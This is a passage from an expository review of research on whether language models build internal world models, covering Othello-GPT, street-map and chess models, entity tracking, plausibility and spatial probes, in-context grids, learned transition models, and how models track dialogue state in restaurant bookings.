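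They propose looking at whole continuations instead. If two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ lead to the same state, then for every continuation $z$,

$$h_1 z \text{ is valid} \iff h_2 z \text{ is valid}$$

and if they lead to different states, at least one continuation must be valid after one history and not after the other. This follows from a classic theorem about formal languages by Myhill and Nerode, and the test needs no probe.

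In a simple example, a driver starts at the south-west corner of a three-by-three grid of street corners and moves one block at a time north (N), east (E), south or west, without leaving the grid. The directions E N and N E both lead to the centre. Suppose a model handles the northern, southern and western edges correctly but has only a shortcut for the eastern edge, which is never to go east after two E's in a row. The shortcut never forbids a legal move, because two E's in a row always end at the eastern edge. But it doesn't stop a driver who has gone east, north and east from going east again and leaving the grid.

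At the centre all four directions are legal, and the model allows all four after either history, so a test of the next step alone detects no error. The continuation E E, however, leaves the grid from the centre. The model rejects it after N E, because the last step would be the third E in a row, but accepts it after E N, because the N interrupts the run. The model therefore treats the centre as two different places. It also fails the other half of the test, telling different places apart, because it allows another E both at the centre, after E N, and at the eastern edge, after E N E.

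Vafa and colleagues applied the test to models trained on directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave the start and destination of a journey, then the directions, turn by turn. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random wandering. The table shows the results for the best model of each kind.

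| Training routes | Parameters | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.5 billion | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 1.5 billion | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models have learned the map by the first two measures, but the models trained on shortest routes fail the other two. Even the model trained on random routes treats pairs of equivalent histories alike only half the time. That model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next step, just as the shortcut passes that check at the centre of the small grid.

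The researchers also tried to draw the map that the models' directions implied. For the model trained on random routes, the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's own. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one, so the model was not just making occasional mistakes with an accurate map.

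Detours made the model trained on shortest routes much less reliable. It normally produced a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. When the experimenters replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, only 69% of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 8% were, even though a legal way to the destination always remained. The model trained on random routes did as well as before when they replaced 10% of its turns, and still succeeded 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters. Shortest routes include few wrong turns, so the model trained on them had little chance to learn what to do after one.

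Othello-GPT showed a similar contrast. The version trained on synthetic games scored 98% on equivalent histories, and detours hardly affected it. The version trained on championship games scored 0%, though this may slightly understate what it learned. Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if the model gives it a probability of at least 1%, and Karvonen's results suggest that a model of human games should predict different moves from the same board if the earlier play suggests different players. But this can't explain illegal moves, and with 10% of its moves replaced, the championship version completed only 5% of games legally.

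The same weakness appeared in much larger language models of that time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about the seating of three people, but it often accepted a further statement after one description of the seating and rejected the same statement after an equivalent description. It treated equivalent descriptions alike in 21% of cases. The test used written answers rather than probabilities, so inconsistent reasoning in those answers could have contributed to the failures.

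### Orbits without a law of force

Planetary orbits follow from a deeper law, unlike the rules of board games and the layout of street maps. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses. Newton later derived them from a force that weakens with the square of the distance between two bodies, and the same law covers falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learns to predict the paths of planets acquires Kepler's kind of knowledge or Newton's.

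The network predicted the paths very accurately. The experimenters then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet at each point. They reasoned that a few examples are enough only for a network already inclined towards the right law, so what a network learns from them reveals its world model. A network that already represented the orbits in Newton's terms should have learned to predict the force easily. This one did not, and the formula they found to fit its predicted forces made no physical sense.

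More data of the same kind is unlikely to fix this on its own. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on why the force failed to emerge, reports the same failure in a network about the size of GPT-2 with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data. One plausible reason is that a network can predict the next point on an orbit by fitting a curve to the earlier points, without using a force. The network may still have represented the planet's position well, and the experiment does not rule out that a different training method could have elicited the force. It does show that a network can predict accurately without having a law it can readily apply to a new question.

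### A bag of heuristics

If a network represents the board well but has no general law, it must compute the board some other way. In 2024, students in a training programme run by Nanda examined individual units of Othello-GPT and published their findings in a blog post, "OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics", which Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. One unit responds if the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Another marks B4 as empty if the token B4 doesn't come before A4 in the text.

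Neither rule is reliable. The capture rule depends only on whether two squares are occupied, although captures also depend on colour. The other fails once someone plays B4 after A4. According to the students, the network has many such rules, each for a small part of the board. Some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the correct board.

Mitchell and her collaborators tried to refute the linear probe results and failed. She accepts that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but she compares its method to Ptolemy's epicycles, the many small circles that ancient astronomers added to their model of the heavens to make it fit, rather than to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She thinks a collection like this would be hard to adapt to a new situation, such as a game on a 10×10 board. The students presented their account as a conjecture,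 and as far as Mitchell knew in 2025, nobody had peer-reviewed their post.

The synthetic version's near-perfect score on equivalent histories is compatible with the bag of heuristics. The test measures only the network's predictions, and a large collection of rules that correct one another can produce the same predictions as a short general procedure. A model that uses the shortcut on the three-by-three grid could also pass, if it had enough other shortcuts for the cases where that one fails.

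### Playing chess against the model

Detours chosen at random may miss the positions where such a collection fails. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for those positions deliberately. They trained 24 chess models of 86 million parameters each and wrote a program that plays White against each model. The program makes only legal moves and wins if it gets the model to reply with an illegal one.

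Write $s$ for the moves so far, $W(s)$ for the moves that are legal after them, and $M(b \mid s)$ for the probability the model gives to move $b$. The strongest version of the program plays

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

It tries every legal move $a$, finds the most probable illegal reply $b$ to each, and plays the move whose illegal reply is most probable. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games against each model from openings in that model's training data.

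The model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the program. In ordinary tests, models trained on the larger datasets had made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. If errors were spread evenly, a model that made one illegal move in 1,000 would get through 75 moves without one about 93% of the time. The program caused illegal moves far more often than this because errors cluster in certain positions and it can steer the game towards them.

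More training data consistently helped. With 500,000 random games instead of 10 million, the models lost in at least 99.6% of cases. The kind of data also mattered. A model trained on Karvonen's 16 million human games made an illegal move in only about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this figure overstated the model's grasp of the rules, because it predicts good moves and not merely legal ones, and so mostly kept to familiar positions. When they started new games with 10, 20 or 30 random moves by each player, its failure rate rose to 67%, 79% and 86%, still below that of the model trained on random games. The clear advantage that random data had on the street map therefore did not appear in chess.

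Balogh and Jelasity also trained some models with a new objective, which was to spread their probability evenly over all the legal moves instead of predicting the one move a player chose. This should teach the rules more directly, and they report some benefit for models trained on random games. But many of these models became unreliable as soon as a game went past 150 moves, the greatest length in the training data, so they did worse over whole games. Against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random, the model trained on 10 million random games failed 67% of the time with the ordinary objective and 87% with the new one. The rules of chess don't change after 150 moves, so what these models had learned was tied to the length of the text.

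Other models were trained to predict moves and, through a linear probe, the state of the board. The added training barely changed how often they failed. Attacks meant to make the probe misread the board were also weak. When these attacks made the model trained on human games play an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the model played the move even though the probe's board was accurate enough to rule it out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes read has little influence on the moves.

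Karvonen's interventions seem to show the opposite, but the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the move is nearly settled. Karvonen's best interventions on his smaller model covered layers 4 to 7 of 8. When he altered a single layer, 86% of the moves suited the new board at layer 5 but only 43% at layer 8. Most likely, the middle layers use the board to find a move, and the information left in the last layer no longer has much effect. This doesn't explain the illegal moves, and nobody has yet repeated Karvonen's interventions on the positions where the attacks succeed.

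### Partial and local world models

Whether these networks have a world model depends on the part of the world and the kind of history being tested. Othello-GPT represents the board accurately after nearly any sequence of legal moves, and altering that representation changes its play accordingly. The chess models do the same for games like those they were trained on, but do it less well as games become less like those. The street models can usually identify the car's location, but they don't reliably treat it as the same location when the car gets there by a different route.

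The differences depend a good deal on how much of the world the training data covers. Random games and random routes include mistakes and detours that expert games and shortest routes leave out. The complexity of the rules presumably matters too, since 10 million random games were not enough for chess. Training on prediction alone produced both the representations and their gaps, without anyone labeling states or saying which outputs they preferred.

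The same test could apply to the restaurant assistant. One customer asks for a table for four on Friday at seven. Another asks for a table for two at the same time, then writes "make it four". If both then ask to come at eight instead, the assistant should move a booking for four each time. If it moves a booking for four for the first customer but a booking for two for the second, it has recorded the same request in two different ways, even if it confirmed "a table for four" to both.

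## What models trained on ordinary text represent about the world they describe

The networks trained on games and routes each learned a single world, such as Othello or the streets of Manhattan, from a very large number of examples. In ordinary text, almost every document describes a different situation. A model trained on such text has to infer the facts of a particular kitchen or restaurant booking from the prompt and whatever its parameters encode about kitchens and restaurants in general.

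### Three boxes and two moves

Entity tracking means keeping track of where things are, or what condition they are in, as a text goes on. Researchers often test models on this with a task that Kim and Schuster published in 2023. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses a version in which the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions to put objects into boxes, take them out, or move them between boxes. The prompt ends with a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the".

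A prompt with three boxes and two moves is enough to show the difficulty: "The apple is in Box 1, the key is in Box 2, the coin is in Box 3. Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 2. Move the key from Box 2 to Box 3."

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | apple | key | coin |
| After the first move | empty | apple, key | coin |
| After the second move | empty | apple | coin, key |

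If the prompt then ends with "Box 2 contains the", the correct continuation is "apple". A network that copies from the first sentence will output "key", and so will one that picks the last object mentioned with Box 2. To answer correctly, a network must account for both moves, because the first puts the apple in and the second takes the key out. Copying works only for boxes that no instruction affects, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) treats those boxes as trivial cases.

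Even copying requires the network to record which object goes with which box, an association called binding. If its hidden states reflected only that the text mentions an apple, a key, a coin and three boxes, the network could only guess which box holds which object. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) found internal structure that identifies which entity and attribute belong together, something like a shared tag. Entity tracking depends on binding, but it also requires the network to replace one binding with another when an object moves.

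The 2024 work on code compared models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 families and concluded that training on code improves entity tracking. This is plausible because programs constantly assign a value to a variable and then change it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports entity tracking in models with fewer than a billion parameters. In one of the short stories it uses as test items, Dora puts a photo into a bag. She later takes it out of the bag in the correct continuation and out of a drawer in the incorrect one.

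A network might answer correctly without updating its representation after each move. Ravulapalli and Chadha used probes to look for an updated representation in the boxes task. The probes recovered the initial contents with 54 to 87% accuracy, but the current contents with only 0 to 29%. In the example, they would recover "key" for Box 2 much more reliably than "apple". The network may store the current contents in a form that these probes miss, so the result doesn't show that it fails to track them.

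The same researchers had more success with Python programs in which a variable changes value. In six models, when the model gave the wrong final value, a probe still found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the available values would. But the model's own output scores were at least as informative as the probe, and the right value often had the second-highest score. With other programs and other models, the probes did no better than guessing. So there is some evidence that text models represent a changed state, but it is weaker than the evidence that Othello-GPT represents its board.

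### Binding and the size of the model

The role of model size is clearer in simple binding, without any moves. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested Pythia, a family of open base models with saved copies from many points in training, on the noun-and-action task. They used six pairs instead of eight, which raises the probe's baseline to one in six, or about 17%, and put the probe on a middle layer.

| Parameters | Correlation between training time and probe accuracy | Readable after training? |
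|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.24 | no |
| 410 million | 0.47 | no |
| 1 billion | 0.89 | yes |
| 1.4 billion | 1.00 | yes |
| 6.9 billion | 0.96 | yes |

The correlation compares the order in which the copies were saved during training with their order by accuracy, so 1.00 means accuracy rose with each successive copy. For the two smallest models, the correlation was not statistically significant and accuracy ended near one in six. The three larger models finished between 65% and 71%. The binding therefore becomes readable somewhere between 410 million and 1 billion parameters in this family, and increasing the size from 1 billion to 6.9 billion adds little accuracy. A linear probe could still have missed a binding that the small models store in another form.

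Models with fewer than a billion parameters may succeed at the story task because following one photo through a short story is easier than keeping track of six arbitrary pairings across a run of random tokens. The model size needed for binding probably depends on how many pairings there are and what comes between them and the question.

Interventions on the 1.4-billion-parameter model also became more useful as training went on. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, the experimenters pushed the hidden state towards the probe's answer. This lowered the model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000, but raised it from 32% to 75% at step 143,000, the end of training.

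The early network could already respond to a corrected binding. At step 8,000, the experimenters repaired 239 of 298 errors by pushing towards the known right answer, compared with 56 when they used the probe's answer. An inaccurate probe may therefore explain much of the early failure. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, pushing towards the right answer also became much more effective during training, so there the network's response probably changed too.

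### Unlikely, impossible and meaningless events

A model also needs some general knowledge of what can happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how language models represent four kinds of event. For example, cooling a drink with ice is probable, cooling it with snow is improbable, cooling it with fire is impossible, and cooling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing one can cool a drink with.

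They took pairs of sentences that differed only in this respect and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop. If $r_i^{+}$ is the hidden state for the more plausible sentence of pair $i$ and $r_i^{-}$ the one for the less plausible, the average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

To classify a new pair of sentences, they computed the dot product of each hidden state with $\bar v$ and labeled the sentence with the higher result more plausible. They calculated a separate direction for each pair of the four categories and tested the directions on sentences from other datasets. Some of these sentences were deliberately misleading. For instance, "The laptop bought the teacher" has the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop," so a method based only on which words occur together could not tell them apart.

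In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified the sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better. This makes sense because a sentence can be improbable for many reasons, including rare words. According to Brown University's April 2026 account of the research, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, the directions distinguished even improbable events from impossible ones with about 85% accuracy.

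The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models got larger, as training went on, and from earlier to later layers. Models first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

The directions also predicted where people disagree. Lepori, Hu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers, using each sentence's position along three of the directions, and then predicted the answers for a sentence it had not seen. For Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in its 9-billion-parameter version, the results included these:

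| Someone is about to... | People who said it was possible | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability barely distinguishes these events, while the directions put them in roughly the right order. Models can presumably learn what people find possible from human-written text, without anyone marking sentences as possible or impossible. The directions match people's opinions, though, and people can be wrong about physics. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that adding these directions to the hidden states changes what the models write, but most of the study concerns reading the categories rather than using them.

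The binding and plausibility tests measure different abilities, so the thresholds of at most 1 billion for binding and 2 billion for plausibility do not show that models learn to bind first. The binding test measures whether the network keeps what it has just read. Its pairings change on every trial, so knowledge from training cannot supply the answer. The plausibility test measures whether the network has learned, from its training text, a general distinction that carries over from one set of sentences to another. A network could easily pass either test and fail the other. For example, it could remember that Anna ordered the soup without representing that nobody can eat soup with a rumour.

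The figure of 2 billion is also rough. Smaller models could already pick out inconceivable sentences within the original dataset, and the sharp improvement was on the other datasets. Four of the six models below the line were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, while all the models above it were much newer. Better training data may therefore explain part of the difference, though this is less of a concern for the comparison within Pythia.

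### Left, right and behind

Work from 2009 showed that the patterns in which words occur together encode some geography, and Gurnee and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) that language models develop structured representations of space and time. However, a model can know where Rome is without being able to follow a described scene.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. They used short invented scenes, such as a cup above a table with a book to the cup's left, which combined 61 objects with six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

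They also tested whether the directions for these relations behave like directions in real space. "Below" should be the reverse of "above", and adding "above" to "right" should give the direction for "above and right". The match was good after they reduced the hidden states to the few dimensions that best distinguish the relations. At layer 24, the sum of two directions in a plane was then off by an average of only 6 degrees, compared with 67 in the full hidden states. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually about 90 degrees apart, so 67 degrees is closer than chance but far from a match. The spatial geometry is one part of what the hidden states contain, and the reduction may make it look tidier.

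To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the hidden state of the last token and asked where the object was. The answer matched the added direction 74% of the time overall, with rates of 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it consists of several words, but that cannot explain the failure with "behind", which is a single word.

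The experiment shows that the directions can change the model's statements about position. It is weaker evidence that the model has moved the object in an internal scene, because the answer only names the edited relation. A better test would change the cup's position and then ask where the book is relative to the table. If the model had moved the cup in an internal scene, the book's reported position should change with the cup's.

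### A new world in the prompt

In all these scenes, the words keep their usual meanings. A prompt that gives words new meanings is a harder case. In a 2025 experiment by Park and colleagues, each square of a grid has an unrelated word, such as "city" or "wing", and the prompt lists the words in the order a random walk visits them. The model can learn that "city" is next to "wing" only from the walk, because the words' ordinary meanings don't imply it.

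Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the experiment with three Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They used two sizes of grid, and lines of 16 or 25 words. To measure how well the hidden states reflect the layout, let $h_i$ be the average hidden state for word $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The measure is

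$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

which is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. Take three words in a line and suppose each hidden state is a single number. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 2 and those between all pairs to 6, so $E$ is 1/3. With 0, 2 and 1, the middle word has moved away from its neighbours and $E$ rises to 5/6. In the experiments, $E$ generally fell as the walk got longer, so the models were picking up the layout.

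The models had much more trouble using the layout than representing it. When the walk formed the start of their own reply, they usually continued with a word that was a legal next step. When the same walk was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens, they did much worse, and longer walks did not help. Yet their hidden states reflected the layout at least as well in the second case as in the first.

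In the second, harder task, the prompt followed the walk with up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and then gave a new word to which the model should apply the rule. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the smaller grid. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule when given an explicit map. The hidden states for the same words also reflected the grid less well in the examples, where the models needed it, than in the walk.

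Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but did not solve the problem. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, all from 2025. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the coordinates were listed, the two Gemini models got almost everything right. Newer models may do better. The finding about hidden states applies only to the open models, because the researchers could not examine the hidden states of the others.

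Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that worked examples help. Their main experiments used Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and replaced the unrelated words with fruits. The prompt contained up to 32 solved problems before the actual one. Each solved problem had its own walk, its own examples of a two-step move to the right, and the correct answer. Each also placed the fruits differently, so copying the position of "lime" from one problem would not help with the next.

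Accuracy rose with the number of solved problems and then levelled off, for all three models and on all five layouts. It rose even when the solved problems used a different layout from the final one. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues had also tried adding solved problems, without success, but they used at most three and kept every word in the same place.

A probe for which fruits are neighbours was about as accurate with no solved problems as with 32, and $E$ hardly changed for the walk, so the improvement did not come from a better map. But the form of the representation changed. A probe trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them, which suggests that the network stored the layout along different directions when the prompt included solved problems. The fruits' hidden states also came to reflect the layout better in the rule's examples, where Lepori, Linzen and colleagues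 had found the representation degraded.

Matsutani and colleagues then repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted what it read, and compared the effect with random deletions of the same size. Deleting the layout lowered the right answer's probability more, relative to random deletions, when the prompt included solved problems. The models therefore relied on the layout more when given solved problems, though still only partly. The researchers note that some of the gain comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers.

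Including solved problems from other worlds in the prompt also improved results on legal moves in Othello, on web tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The models rarely solved a whole ARC-AGI puzzle, so the researchers measured the share of squares they got right. Copying the input grid scores 51% on this measure in the first version of the test. These results show that the prompts help, but the evidence about why they help comes from the fruit grids.

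The parameters stayed fixed, so the solved problems in the prompt cannot have taught the network anything lasting. They got it to use a representation it was already forming. Further training might do the same, so better answers after training are poor evidence that the training created a world model.

### Training a model to predict the next state

Developers can also train a language model directly as a transition model. Zhu notes that training on records of actions and their results can improve a model's predictions of consequences beyond what general text provides. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested this in five text-only environments. They recorded GPT-4o acting in four of them, including its failures, and used an existing dataset for the fifth. They then fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next response.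 This training used the environments' actual responses and no human preferences.

The table shows how often the predicted response matched the real one exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
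| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Part of the improvement is surely in wording. An exact match requires the environment's own phrasing, which a model not trained on it can only guess. GPT-5 rose from 13% to 49% on SciWorld with three examples, which can't have taught it much science. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the models also received a full description of the starting state, so they did not have to infer what was inside a closed drawer.

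A longer test avoids the problem of wording. An agent (a model that chooses actions) carries out a whole task inside the predicted world, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. They divide the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, the average ratio was between 0.91 and 0.96 in the first three environments but only 0.67 in WebShop. The main problem in WebShop was predicting search results, since a model can't know what a shop has in stock. When the predicted world started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

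The amount of training and model size needed depended on the environment. In the first three, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded episodes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 in StableToolBench. Larger models also helped more in these two environments. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often in the predicted world as in the real one even when the rooms or their layouts were new, so the model had not just memorized particular rooms.

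Prediction quality depended on whose behaviour the training data covered. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, takes actions that GPT-4o would not, and a model trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's episodes in SciWorld predicted the results of those actions poorly. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the same number of episodes came from four agents, 1,000 from each, none of them GPT-4o-mini. This resembles the street maps, where models trained only on the shortest routes failed after a wrong turn.

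A transition model of this kind can help an agent avoid mistakes it cannot undo. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so the researchers had agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to 50. Repeated checks lengthen the record of the task and change how the agent behaves, which may lead it into situations that the transition model predicts less well.

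The predicted worlds were also useful for training. Agents trained on 1,000 successful episodes from the SciWorld model did as well as agents trained on 1,000 real ones. In another experiment, a model learned to predict the environment's responses, then to imitate successful agents, and was finally trained with reinforcement learning. It had a higher success rate than a model that had skipped the first step. The version of *From Word to World* published at the ACL conference (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15% gain on SciWorld.

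## How a model keeps track of a conversation

Suppose the customer who needs a table on Friday first asks for a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre. A few messages later, the customer writes that their parents are coming, so the restaurant should be moderately priced instead. The dialogue state is what the customer is asking for at that point, which is a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the centre.

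### A table or a transcript

Older booking systems store the dialogue state explicitly, in a table of slots (types of constraint, such as price range) and their values. One component updates the table after each message, and the system then searches its database for entries that match it.

| Slot | After the first request | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Area | centre | centre |
| Food | Italian | Italian |
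| Price range | cheap | moderate |

Once the component has replaced "cheap", the old value can't affect the search. A language model usually has no such table. It writes the search query directly from the whole transcript, which includes both prices.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for the dialogue state inside eight language models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2). The models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and all were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow instructions. The dialogues came from MultiWOZ, which covers hotels, restaurants and other services in a city, and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), which covers 45 services.

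### Slots at the end, values where the user stated them

The researchers fitted linear probes to the hidden state of the last token before the model writes its query. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items reported. A probe that reported area, food and parking for this customer would get two of its three slots right and find two of the three real ones, for an F1 of 0.67. The actual probes scored 0.752 to 0.808 on which slots the user had constrained, depending on the model, and 0.926 to 0.976 on the domain, such as restaurants or hotels.

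The values themselves were much harder to read from the last token. Dokme and Heck tested probes on 3,255 cases in which the user had stated a value exactly three turns earlier. The probes identified the value with 96.1 to 99.3% accuracy from the words where the user had stated it, but with only 18.2 to 31.3% accuracy from the last token.

High accuracy at the words themselves is unsurprising, because the hidden states for "cheap" start from that word's vector and later messages can't alter them. The low accuracy at the last token is more informative, because the network's design allows it to gather all the current values there, as the table does. These models apparently don't, at least not in a form that the probes can detect.

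The values became readable one step later, when the experimenters added the slot name after the last token. A probe on the new final token then recovered the value with 61.8 to 94.2% accuracy. This suggests that the models look up a value on demand, when its slot name appears in the query. Names and times were exceptions and remained hard to read.

### After the customer changes the price

In 304 SGD cases where a user changed a value, probes could read both the old and the new value where the user had stated them. Choosing between the two, the probes identified the old value with 86.8 to 89.8% accuracy and the new one with 88.5 to 94.1%. The network therefore still has access to "cheap" after the user has changed the price, and has to select the price that applies.

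A probe on the last token was barely better than guessing at identifying which of two values to use. It was tested on constructed dialogues, in pairs that had the same two values but differed in the final cue about which one to use. The probe was right 51 to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nonlinear probes on four of the models did no better.

Some of the models did much better than the probe. Llama-70B chose the right value in both dialogues for 72.1% of pairs, but Qwen-7B did so for only 2.7%. Qwen-7B was right on 43% of individual dialogues, so it usually got one dialogue of a pair right and the other wrong, as a model that ignored the final cue would. The three best models chose correctly in 76 to 82% of the dialogues that the probe got wrong. They may store the answer in a form that the probe misses, or work it out only as they write the value.

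### Blocking and swapping the user's words

To test whether the models take values from the words in which users stated them, Dokme and Heck stopped all later tokens from taking information from those words. The share of cases in which the models produced the correct value fell from 47.3–60.5% to 20.2–23.9%. Blocking equally long stretches of text elsewhere changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The readings from the probes for active slots barely changed. So with "Italian" blocked, a model would typically still represent that the customer had asked for some kind of food, but often couldn't supply the right one.

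The researchers also swapped values. They replaced the hidden states at the stated value $v_a$ with those from a copy of the dialogue in which the user had asked for $v_b$, and measured

$$m = \log P(v_b) - \log P(v_a)$$

which is positive when the model prefers the swapped-in value. The average rose by between 6.55 and 14.22, depending on the model, and changed from negative to positive in all eight. The smallest change was in Mistral-24B, from −3.47 to 3.08. That corresponds to going from odds of about 32 to 1 for the original value to about 22 to 1 for the new one. The models now wrote the swapped-in value 57.5 to 67.0% of the time, compared with 8.5 to 12.3% before. Inserting random or unrelated hidden states did not reverse the preference.

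A further experiment found that replacing a value weakens its influence but doesn't remove it. In each of 214 pairs of dialogues, the customer gives one value, proposes another, and then tells the assistant to apply the change in one dialogue and ignore it in the other. The first value is in the same place in both dialogues, but is current only when the change is ignored. Blocking the first value reduced the model's preference for it by an average of 14.66 on the same logarithmic scale when it was current, and by 6.31 when the customer had replaced it.

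Immediately after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. Later messages may have repeated the new value, and the experimenters left those repetitions in place, so the result does not mean that these four models went back to recommending cheap restaurants.

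In simulated conversations, the models fairly rarely used an old value instead of the new one. Qwen-7B did so 29 times after 753 changes, and Llama-8B did so 121 times after 884 changes. Blocking the old mention corrected 61% of these errors for Qwen-7B (17 of 28, leaving out one case that lacked a suitable control) and 39% for Llama-8B (47 of 121). Blocking unrelated or random text corrected 7 to 11%, so the old mention does cause some of these errors. However, the experimenters knew which mention was out of date, and a working assistant would have to identify it.

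### Why a model leaves out a constraint

Models also fail by leaving out a constraint. A query for Italian restaurants in the centre that omits the user's price range would return expensive places too. Qwen-7B left out 687 constraints in 2,379 searches. Dokme and Heck sorted these omissions using two measurements. The probe on the last token showed whether the model represented the slot as active. They then supplied the slot's name and checked whether the model gave the current value a higher probability than the most likely alternative.

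They also tried a simple repair, adding the name of the missing slot to the model's query and letting the model fill in the value.

| What the measurements showed | Qwen-7B omissions | Repaired | Llama-8B omissions | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot not active | 230 | 48% | 152 | 13% |
| Slot active, but a wrong value preferred | 38 | 13% | 28 | 4% |
| Slot active and right value not outscored, but constraint not written | 197 | 93% | 72 | 49% |
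| Unclear | 222 | 55% | 113 | 13% |

If Qwen-7B has information about the price range and prefers "moderate" but writes neither the slot's name nor its value, prompting it with "pricerange:" nearly always fixes the omission. If it prefers "cheap", the same prompt usually produces "cheap". Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers had already supplied the slot's name when they measured which value the model preferred.

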